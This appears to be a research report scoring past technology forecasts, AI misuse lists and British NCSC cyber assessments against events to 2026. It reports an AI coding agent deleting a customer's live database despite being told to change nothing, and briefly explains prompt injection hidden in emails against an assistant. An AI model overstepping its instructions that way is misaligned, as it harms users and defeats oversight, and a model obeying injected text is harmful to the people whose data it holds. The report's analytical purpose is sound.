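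The American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who forecast without a panel, were overconfident. In 1967 they published a list of 100 innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a group of technologists and futurists rated the list and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

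Technology forecasts aren't always too optimistic, however. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts from many sources overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Adding a few years to every expert's date would therefore make some forecasts more accurate and others less so.

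### From 14% to 89%

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports much better results than Fye and colleagues found. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in about 2020. They used five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They dropped anything too vague to judge, which left 81 statements, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements they felt qualified to judge, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average grade was 0.76.

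Fye and colleagues, by contrast, found that only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of those with shorter horizons. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period before or after the stated year. For a prediction made in 1996 about 2020, that would mean roughly 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti counted anything that existed by 2020, so a weapon that arrived in 2005 would be a success by their standard but not by Fye and colleagues'. The weapon also needed only to work in trials, be on sale or be in experimental use in any technologically advanced country. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as on technology. Their figure therefore measures foresight about capability and provides almost no information about foresight about use.

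Under a looser standard, a statement counted as correct if it had pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still attracting money. By that measure, 89% of the statements were correct. A statement about a weapon could meet this standard even if engineers had pursued the weapon for 25 years and still could not field it.

The first global conservation scan, which had a shorter list of topics, shows how scoring affects the hit rate. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed their own scan in *Ten years on*, following its 15 topics through the scientific literature and news media. They found that five topics had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The hit rate is 33% if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate ones do too. News coverage is also a doubtful measure of effect. Synthetic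 meat was among the five topics with widespread effects, although no country had yet approved meat grown from animal cells for sale.

Generous scoring gives success rates of about 70–75% in Japan, in conservation and in the American military study, while stricter scoring of the Japanese and conservation lists gives a third or less. The organisers of the conservation scan say in The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) that their most successful issues were often specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Their false alarms cost little, because the scan costs at most £9,000 a year, or about £600 for each issue on the list.

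None of these three studies counted the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, since an army may face an enemy armed with a weapon it didn't foresee. The summary of Kott and Perconti (2025) in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* omits this warning, puts accuracy at "76% or better" and recommends long-term forecasting to NATO's research planners.

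### How much the old forecasts can show

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate past long-range forecasts had been for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past exercises, including the studies by Kott and Perconti, Albright, and Fye and colleagues.

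Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be true or false depending on what "reliable" means. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody collected the data needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so readers can't tell confident errors from cautious ones. Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their answers.

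Muehlhauser's most damaging point is that a success rate means little without knowing how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions, because anyone can score well by predicting easy things. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 30-year study of mental health care in which experts got 13 of 18 predictions right, or 72%. Each prediction was that something would or would not happen, so guessing by coin toss would have got nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in 20.

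Measured accuracy also depends on who judges the forecasts. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he had helped to write in the 1990s. One was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, but still rated it "on track".

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view of past forecasts in *the track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. For the piece, the research firm Arb went through about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and scored hundreds of predictions, most of them looking at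 least 30 years ahead. These writers were famous for their stories, so choosing them avoided the usual mistake of studying people known for having been right. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, from things already generally known to things that no existing trend suggested.

Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were detailed and far from obvious, but thought many of Heinlein's correct ones were too easy, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. He concluded that the record was mediocre but not hopeless, and that forecasts of AI deserve more trust because people have put much more work into them. He admitted that he had no benchmark for "fine" and that others could read the same results differently.

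Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* took its sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and, according to a summary in *dan luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, judged their record "overall quite bad". Luu and Karnofsky used different samples, so neither result refutes the other. Karnofsky's evidence contradicts the claim that long-range prediction is always worthless. But it gives little support to his view that careful work makes AI forecasts better, because no one in his sample did the kind of work he thinks matters.

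### Whether the rates carry over to AI

Forecasts about computing and related technologies have tended to be more accurate than others, which is a good reason to expect AI forecasts to beat the average. In Kott and Perconti's study, statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, and under half in other fields. In Japan, a high share of information technology forecasts were also fully realised. Albright's explanation is that computing power was already growing, and its cost falling, steadily enough in 1967 for people to project both trends decades ahead.

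AI has similar trends, but Ganguli and colleagues showed that a smooth trend in a model's average performance can hide abrupt changes in what it can do. In the Japanese surveys, information technology stood out for topics that came true after experts had rated them unimportant, and its failed forecasts more often failed because another technology had done the job first. A panel can therefore correctly predict that computers will gain an ability but misjudge how much it will matter or what form it will take.

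The scores from health scanning transfer least well to AI. Drug trials take years, and Doos (2016) notes in a separate paper that most companies begin discussing a likely licensing date during phase II. Health scanners can therefore follow a named product, intended for a particular disease, through known stages. An AI company can train a model in secret, finish within months and announce it on the day of release. Even after release, the model has no short list of intended uses. Without a pool of known candidates, the 73% specificity has no equivalent for an AI scan. AI scanners should also expect a sensitivity below 71%, because they may be unable to see the most important candidates.

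Shortly before February 1997, experts answering the sixth Japanese survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. That month, researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way and born the previous July. Yokoo attributes the error to the use of the median, which hides the views of the few people who expect a breakthrough. But the panel was also forecasting something that a laboratory had already done and not yet made public. Outsiders who try to predict the next AI model are usually in the same position.

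Time horizons also differ, since much of the evidence from Japan and the American military covers 20 years or more, while many AI lists look one to five years ahead. Shorter forecasts are generally more accurate, but they leave less room for error. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a three-year forecast has to be right to within 11 months. Even at horizons of one to five years, fewer than four in ten of the forecasts they examined succeeded, so an AI list with two fifths of its items right and on time would match that record.

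## Whether lists of AI misuse named the harms that arrived

Between February 2018 and November 2020, three groups published lists of ways criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI, hoping to give the authorities time to act. University College London's *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), which announced one of the lists, urged policymakers to anticipate AI crimes before new "crime harvests" occurred. ChatGPT was released two years after the last list, and there is now enough evidence to assess the lists' accuracy.

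### How the groups made their lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Specialists in AI safety, drones, cyber security, autonomous weapons and counter-terrorism heard background talks, imagined attacks in small groups and then discussed defences. After another year of research, 26 authors described 19 kinds of attack on computers, on people and property, and on politics.

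"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, covered only technologies that existed at least as research demonstrations or were plausible within five years, so its forecast period ended in February 2023. It was also limited to deliberate attacks, which excluded mass unemployment and unintended harms such as biased software. The paper did not present its scenarios as definitive forecasts, and it predicted that people would invent malicious uses that nobody at the workshop behind it had foreseen.

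University College London brought together 31 people from universities, business, police and government in February 2019. The organisers had already collected examples of AI crime from research, news and fiction. Small groups rated each crime on how much harm it would do, how far it would achieve the criminal's aim ("profit"), how feasible it was, and how hard it would be to stop. They placed the crimes on a grid with seven columns, which had room for one, two, three, four, three, two and one crimes. This forced them to single out a few extreme cases, but it meant that a rating showed only how a crime compared with the others on the grid.

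The organisers averaged and standardised the ratings, then combined them:

severity = the smaller of (feasibility + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

Suppose a crime scored 1.2 for feasibility and 0.9 for difficulty of stopping, but 0.3 for harm and −0.1 for profit. The two sums are 2.1 and 0.2, so its severity is 0.2. A crime therefore ranked high only if it was both likely to succeed and damaging. Six did:

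- audio and video impersonation, the most serious overall
- driverless vehicles as weapons
- tailored phishing (fraudulent messages written to suit each victim)
- disruption of systems that AI controls
- large-scale blackmail
- fake news written by AI

Another eight crimes ranked in a middle group and six at the bottom. The workshop covered a period of up to 15 years, so most of the crimes it listed cannot be judged false alarms until 2034.

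The third list, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency, Europol. It combined a workshop in March 2020 with a study of what criminals were discussing on underground forums. Trend Micro also searched collections of malicious software for programs that used machine learning, and found none. The list separated already documented misuse from future scenarios, but gave no dates for the scenarios. UNICRI (2020) announced the report that November, five months after OpenAI released GPT-3, so its compilers had seen what a large language model could write.

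### Twelve items against events

Much of the evidence about which harms later occurred comes from two public collections of incidents. The OECD's monitor gathers press reports of AI harms, and the AI Incident Database assigns a number to each incident its editors accept. Both depend on journalists, who cover only some incidents, so they are better evidence that a kind of misuse exists than of how common it is.

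In the table, a misuse has arrived if someone has done it outside a laboratory. The 12 items are a selection covering the main headings of all three lists.

| Item | Listed by | What happened by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | All three, 2018–2020 | Criminals used AI to write convincing phishing emails | Hit |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | All three, 2018–2020 | A British energy firm lost nearly £200,000 in 2019; families lost money in later scams | Hit, but under way before the two 2020 lists |
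| Impersonation on video calls | All three, 2018–2020 | The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 | Hit |
| Automated hacking | All three, 2018–2020 | In 2025 an AI system did most of the work in a spying campaign | Hit, after the 2018 list's deadline |
| Malware made by people with little skill | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, 2020 | A criminal who depended on AI sold ransomware in 2025 | Hit |
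| Large-scale blackmail | University College London, 2020 | A criminal used AI to extort at least 17 organisations in 2025 | Hit |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Brundage and colleagues, 2018; University College London, 2020 | No known attack by February 2023 | False alarm for the 2018 list; open for the other |
| Autonomous drones used by terrorists or criminals | All three, 2018–2020 | Armies used drones that could guide themselves; no known terrorist attack with an AI-controlled swarm by February 2023 | False alarm for the 2018 list; open for the others |
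| Automated propaganda | All three, 2018–2020 | Propagandists used AI text and images | Hit as a use |
| Fake recordings that sway elections | All three, 2018–2020 | Fakes circulated, but nobody measured an effect on a result | Use arrived; harm not shown |
| Attacks on AI systems themselves | All three, 2018–2020 | Attackers manipulated chatbots and assistants, without the predicted breakdown of essential services | Partial hit |
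| Sexual deepfakes | Brundage and colleagues, 2018, in passing; Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, 2020 | Images spread on a mass scale | Hit, but under way before both lists |

Of the 12 items, eight were hits, two arrived in part, and two were false alarms as of the only deadline that has passed. The resulting positive predictive value of 67% is close to the generous scores for older technology forecasts, but it applies only to these items. A selection with more of the robots from the 2018 list would have scored lower.

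The lists anticipated fraud best. OECD's *Cybercriminals Weaponize AI for Global Phishing and Deepfake Scams* (2026) describes criminals using AI for phishing emails and for deepfake videos, which imitate real people. OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) reports that scammers also impersonate tax officials, and that Southeast Asia and the United States are among the regions with the heaviest losses. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) found that impersonation for profit was the most common theme among the 108 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between November 2025 and January 2026.

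Much of what the lists got right was how people would use capabilities that already existed. In 2016, researchers built a system that wrote tailored phishing messages on Twitter, and by 2017 a company was selling voice imitation. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. The fraud against the British energy firm came in March 2019, 13 months after they published. University College London held its workshop a month before that fraud but published the results 17 months after it, so only the participants had the warning beforehand.

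Experts predicted AI-assisted hacking too early. In a 2017 survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of attendees at the Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year. Three years later, Trend Micro had still found no malicious software that used AI. The clearest cases came in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to break into organisations, sort through stolen financial records and decide how much ransom to demand. In November, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, with the model doing 80–90% of the work.

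### Counting only the specific wording

Broad categories make it easy to count a prediction as correct. "Attacks on AI systems" could cover anything from a prank on a chatbot to a national power cut, and "automated propaganda" was almost certain to appear. A stricter test compares events with the narrowest description that any of the lists gave for each item, leaving out the short fictional stories.

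| Item | Narrowest wording | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Automatic messages built from a victim's online data, in the style of the victim's real contacts | Not shown at scale |
| Cloned voice | A call for money from an acquaintance who seems to be in distress | Yes |
| Video calls | A fake son or daughter asks elderly parents for money | Not shown |
| Hacking | AI probes many systems in parallel, then attacks them simultaneously | Partly |
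| Low-skill malware | A plain description is enough to produce working code | Yes |
| Blackmail | AI combs personal data and writes threats to masses of individuals | Partly; the known victims were organisations |
| Driverless vehicles | One attacker coordinates many vehicles | No |
| Drones | Criminals soon obtain tiny explosive drones that recognise faces | No known case |
| Propaganda | Personalised messages to voters in swing districts | Not shown |
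| Elections | A fake appears just before polling day, when there is no time to correct it | Yes |
| Attacks on AI | Widespread power failures, gridlock and breakdown of food supplies | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Offenders make explicit images of children and use them for coercion | Yes |

Under strict scoring, the number of hits falls from eight to four, or 33%. The first global conservation scan dropped from 73% to 33% when its reviewers counted only widespread effects, so AI misuse lists seem about as sensitive to strict scoring as other scans.

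This rule is harsh because a list loses credit for adding detail. The fraudsters who targeted Arup impersonated an employee's colleagues rather than someone's children, but a company that had prepared for fake faces on video calls would have been better protected in either case. The narrow score understates how useful the lists could have been to a sensible reader, though the broad score overstates how much information they gave.

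All four specific hits came from Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol. Publishing last helped them, but they had also looked at what criminals were buying and discussing. Their distress-call scenario closely matches a 2025 case reported by TechRound, in which a woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. They also predicted that GPT-3's ability to turn descriptions into code would produce a new generation of unskilled attackers. Anthropic's 2025 example of such an attacker was a ransomware seller who appeared unable to build the software without AI's help. The three organisations also made the prediction about face-recognising drones, saying it was "safe to assume" that criminals would have them soon. They learned a good deal about fraud and software from their forum research, but nothing useful about weapons.

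"Snake oil", the sale of fraudulent services that supposedly use AI, was in the middle of University College London's ranking and also matched a real harm. AI Incident Database's *Consumers* describes a worldwide investment fraud, under names such as "Quantum AI", that used deepfake endorsements and imitation news sites. The database dates the fraud to January 2020, seven months before the ranking appeared.

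### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes were the first widespread misuse of the technology. At the end of 2017 an anonymous Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, and Reddit banned such material within months. Brundage and colleagues, who were finishing their report at the time, gave the episode one paragraph. They treated it mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video evidence, and as proof that websites could slow the spread of a harmful tool. They did not treat the women in the videos as victims of a distinct kind of attack.

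The London ranking of 20 crimes did not include making sexual images without consent. The closest entries were impersonation, blackmail and AI-assisted stalking, and the workshop put stalking in the bottom group. Its organisers explained that such crimes were extremely damaging but focused on single individuals, "with no meaningful scope for operating at scale". That assumption was wrong for sexual images. Once software could make one in seconds, thousands of people could do so at once, targeting anyone who had posted a photograph.

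Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had better evidence. They cited a count by the company Deeptrace, which found about 15,000 deepfake videos online in September 2019, 96% of them pornographic. They described simple phone apps and predicted that offenders would make sexual images of children. Yet they asked why criminals had been so slow to adopt deepfakes, setting aside the pornography that made up nearly all deepfakes. One of their seven future scenarios concerned children, but none treated the abuse of adult women as a harm in itself.

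The warning therefore existed by 2020 and included figures, but governments took years to act on it. The AI Incident Database records an early school case from October 2023, in which deepfake nudes reportedly targeted female students at Westfield High School in New Jersey. In May 2025, the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request. The British Parliament made creating them a crime in June 2025, but ministers had not brought the offence into force by the end of the year.

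In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. The results appeared in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many were edited photographs of real people.

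X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. British ministers hurried to bring the new offence into force. These responses all followed the harm and came about five years after the police list and almost eight years after the Oxford list.

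The warnings clearly came early enough to act on. But most of the measures that governments and platforms had adopted were for detecting or removing images that already existed, or punishing the people who shared them. Other large developers had rules and filters to stop their image tools from producing sexual pictures of real people, so xAI could have prevented much of the abuse before release. The lists described misuse involving criminals, underground markets and obscure apps, which gave regulators little reason to check a feature that a large company was about to offer to everyone.

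This case fits neither the listing view nor the resilience view well. Somebody named the harm precisely and early, as holders of the listing view would hope, but that protected few people. Holders of the resilience view want governments to prepare to respond, as the American removal rule did, but the rule did not bind platforms until May 2026, four months too late to help the victims of Grok.

### Election deepfakes

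Fake recordings of politicians received far more official attention. All three lists included them. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol expected a fake to do most damage on the last day before a vote, because people usually expose fakes quickly. In September 2023, 34 months later, a fake audio recording circulated in Slovakia two days before a parliamentary election. It seemed to capture Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party that came second, discussing how to buy votes.

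Nobody has shown that the deepfake changed enough votes to swing the election, although many people took the result as proof that it had. The winner led by about five percentage points, which other issues could explain, including the war in Ukraine and the previous government's unpopularity. The case confirms the prediction about timing, but it is still unclear whether the predicted harm occurred.

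The fears grew in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held elections. In January a political consultant paid for automated calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. American regulators fined the consultant $6 million. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

Later studies measured how many fakes there were, who saw them and what they were for:

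- Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), examined every case in a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. In 39 of the 78 there was no intent to deceive. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate or voice their own messages. The two also estimated what the deceptive material would have cost to make without AI, and found that cheap alternatives would usually have served as well.
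- Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Exposure was concentrated among people who already agreed with the message.
- Meta (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated.

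None of these studies measured the effect of fakes on votes. Meta had an interest in a reassuring answer, and its figure covers only posts that fact-checkers examined. The other two studies relied on cases that became public, so they would miss a fake that spread through private messages. Together, the three are good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would overwhelm elections in 2024, but weaker evidence that no fake affected an election anywhere.

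In February 2024, twenty companies promised to detect and label deceptive election content, and several of them blocked requests for images of candidates. Companies might cite these steps as evidence that the warnings worked. The steps are specific decisions linked to the warnings, but the evidence that they could have prevented the harm is weak. If propagandists could make equally effective material with ordinary editing software, blocking AI tools would have stopped little.

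Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had partly expected this. Their explanation of why criminals had been slow to take up deepfakes fitted 2024 better than their scenario for the future did. They gave three reasons: the fakes had a short life, convincing ones needed skill, and older methods were cheaper and worked better. They also described a 2019 video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody had simply slowed down to make her seem drunk, which caused as much controversy as a deepfake.

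The organisers of the London workshop thought that anxieties at the time about election interference had shaped the ratings, and that some of those concerns might fade. During the workshop, news broke of a language model supposedly too dangerous to release, which strengthened the delegates' belief that AI-written fake news was feasible.

Brundage and colleagues also warned that convincing forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence, and this has happened. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a rally for his opponent, Kamala Harris, was AI-generated. Such denials require no deepfake, so counts of deepfakes leave them out. Fakes also remain common in wartime. The AI Incident Database includes a satellite-style image from February 2026 that purported to show American radar equipment in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian strike.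 It gained millions of views, and fact-checkers traced it to older imagery of a site in Bahrain.

### Harms that no list named

To find harms that the lists missed, one has to start with recent incidents and search the lists for each of them, because scoring a list's own entries covers only the harms it named. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes six kinds of incident among the 101 numbered between August and October 2025. The lists include three of them: crime operations with live deepfakes, scam networks that buy advertisements, and disinformation campaigns. They omit the other three: product changes that made platforms worse, accidental exposure of data, and risks to young people from chatbots.

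The lists' sensitivity is about 50% when counted by kind of harm. It would be much higher if counted by incident, because scams, which the lists named, dominate the database. Neither figure is precise, because the editors chose the headings for convenience and the database includes old incidents submitted only recently. Atherton reports that the database's intake rose to 148 between May and July 2026, but this may partly reflect more reporting. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts press reports into 14 themes, including child safety and health, and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others while some are fading. These trends measure press attention, which can change independently of harm.

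Emotional dependence on chatbots is the clearest omission from the lists. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and encouraged him. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which was 1.2 million people out of about 800 million.

Brundage and colleagues came close when they predicted that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations, but they were thinking of fraudsters who would exploit that trust. The London ranking and the scenarios from Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol have no such entry. Each group had begun by asking what attackers would want, and this harm has no attacker. It would be unfair to fault Brundage and colleagues, who had excluded unintended harms, but a government that relied on the three lists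 would still not have been warned.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the 1970s about how quickly people had become emotionally involved with ELIZA, his very simple chatbot of 1966. A scanning team that had included psychologists and asked how lonely people might use a fluent machine could have listed emotional dependence on chatbots without predicting anything about the technology except its fluency.

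AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, have produced another group of incidents. The AI Incident Database reported a pronounced cluster of them between February and April 2026. Some agents make destructive mistakes. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after being told to change nothing. Because the lists focused on malicious people, they also excluded accidents like this.

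Attackers can also hide instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The flaw could have leaked a company's data without any employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

No list described that attack, but two partly anticipated it. Brundage and colleagues warned that attackers would exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI, including through inputs designed to mislead it. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol came closer in 2020, describing an attack in which a smart speaker obeys commands that people nearby cannot hear. In both attacks, the machine fails to distinguish its owner's instructions from an attacker's. In 2020 they had no example of an assistant that could read its owner's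 correspondence and act on it. Once companies began to build such assistants, a reader of the 2020 list could have applied its warning to them before release.

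## Whether government assessments got the timing right

The lists of AI misuse included many of the right harms, but most of their entries had no dates, so nobody can score their timing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, does give dates in its three assessments of how AI will change hacking. The January 2024 assessment looked ahead to 2025, the May 2025 one to 2027, and the autumn 2026 one to 2028. The NCSC's analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources, and state how likely they think each development is.

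### Turning words into probabilities

NCSC expresses probability in words instead of percentages. Each word stands for a range on the probability yardstick, a scale British intelligence analysts share so that "unlikely" means the same thing in every assessment. The table gives each range and the Brier score a forecaster would get by choosing its midpoint.

| Term | Range | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
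|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probably | 55–75% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Reading "unlikely" as 30%, the midpoint of its range, gives a score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. But the midpoint is only a convenient choice. An analyst who meant 25% would score 0.56 or 0.06, and one who meant 35% would score 0.42 or 0.12.

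One result can't show that a judgement was bad, because events with a probability of 30% should happen about three times in ten. If six out of ten events that analysts called "unlikely" happened, the analysts would probably be misusing the word. NCSC has made too few such judgements about AI to be tested this way.

Public accounts of a forecast sometimes change how likely it sounds. In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne predicted that by 2028 attackers would use AI against old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure, the systems that supply essentials such as power, water and health care. He called this "highly likely" according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, but the summary in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*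 says only "likely". Dropping "highly" lowers the midpoint from 85% to 65%, and the penalty if no such attack comes from 0.72 to 0.42. When NCSC made a similar prediction in November, the headlines of The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) and AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) left out the uncertainty.

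### The assessment to 2025

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. NCSC expected the increase to come from improvements to familiar methods. It also estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers, on a scale that rises from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

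| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malicious software and tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
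| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing stolen data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale has no units, so no evidence could show that criminals received moderate help when the NCSC had expected minimal help. The order of the entries is easier to check. The analysts expected novices who deceive people to gain the most, which fits the later record well, since impersonation for profit became the most common theme in the AI Incident Database.

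They were less consistent about malicious software. In the table, novices gain more than organised criminals, but according to the text below it, any gain was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable. The case of the unskilled ransomware seller in 2025 supports the table over the text.

NCSC's clearest dated judgement was that more advanced uses of AI by attackers were unlikely before 2025. The first well-documented cases came during 2025, so this was right as far as the public record shows, and it scores 0.09. However, NCSC was partly wrong to think that sophisticated attacks would require good training data, expertise in AI and money to invest in it. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in November 2025 used Claude, a commercial model, so Anthropic had already paid for the training. NCSC had allowed a "realistic possibility" that these barriers would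 matter less as better models spread, but it gave no date.

The whole assessment also rested on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the glossary defines as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. Stating an assumption helps readers see when a forecast no longer applies, but only if they can tell whether the assumption has failed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024 and sharply improved AI's performance on cyber tasks. Someone defending the assessment could call that a breakthrough to excuse any errors, or call it ordinary progress to claim any successes. It would have been better to define a breakthrough by a score on a named test.

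### Scoring the assessment to 2027

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, issued on 7 May 2025, omits the assumption and instead warns that "technical surprise is likely." This is more candid about the uncertainty, but it can't be proved wrong because the analysts didn't define a surprise.

It is also unclear whether "to 2027" ends on the first or the last day of that year, but either way the period was still running in early December 2026. Predictions about whether something would happen are settled if it had already happened by then, but the other verdicts are provisional.

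| Judgement of May 2025 | Term | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves existing methods and does not create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Most successful attacks used familiar methods | Holding |
| AI makes intrusions more frequent and intense | Almost certain | No clear rise in attacks | Not shown |
| The most significant development is AI that helps find and exploit software flaws | Highly likely | Developers fixed record numbers of flaws | Right about the capability; use by attackers less clear |
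| More kinds of attacker gain access to AI tools for intrusion | Highly likely | Apparently unskilled criminals used AI agents | Hit |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Defensive agents were not ready to rely on | Holding |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | An AI agent carried out most of a ransomware attack | Disputed |

The first judgement has held up well. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). When Horne presented the review, he said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed old weaknesses that people could now find and exploit on a far larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,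 warns cyber chief*). *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ for the magazine of BCS, the British computing society, likewise describes AI as raising the speed of attacks more than their sophistication.

These accounts come mostly from NCSC itself, which has a reason to stress old weaknesses because its main advice is to fix them. The incident figures are stronger evidence than Horne's remark. But whether an attack counts as new depends on the definition. Most people would probably see hiding instructions in an email so that an AI assistant follows them as a new kind of attack. NCSC covered it separately, as an existing technique that attackers would almost certainly use more.

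Incident counts don't support NCSC's second judgement, that AI would almost certainly lead to more frequent and more intense threats. The agency rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before. Unless it changed how it classifies incidents, the number fell by more than half. This doesn't prove that AI failed to help attackers, since there might have been even fewer incidents without it, and NCSC sees only some of them. But there should be clearer evidence for a judgement this confident.

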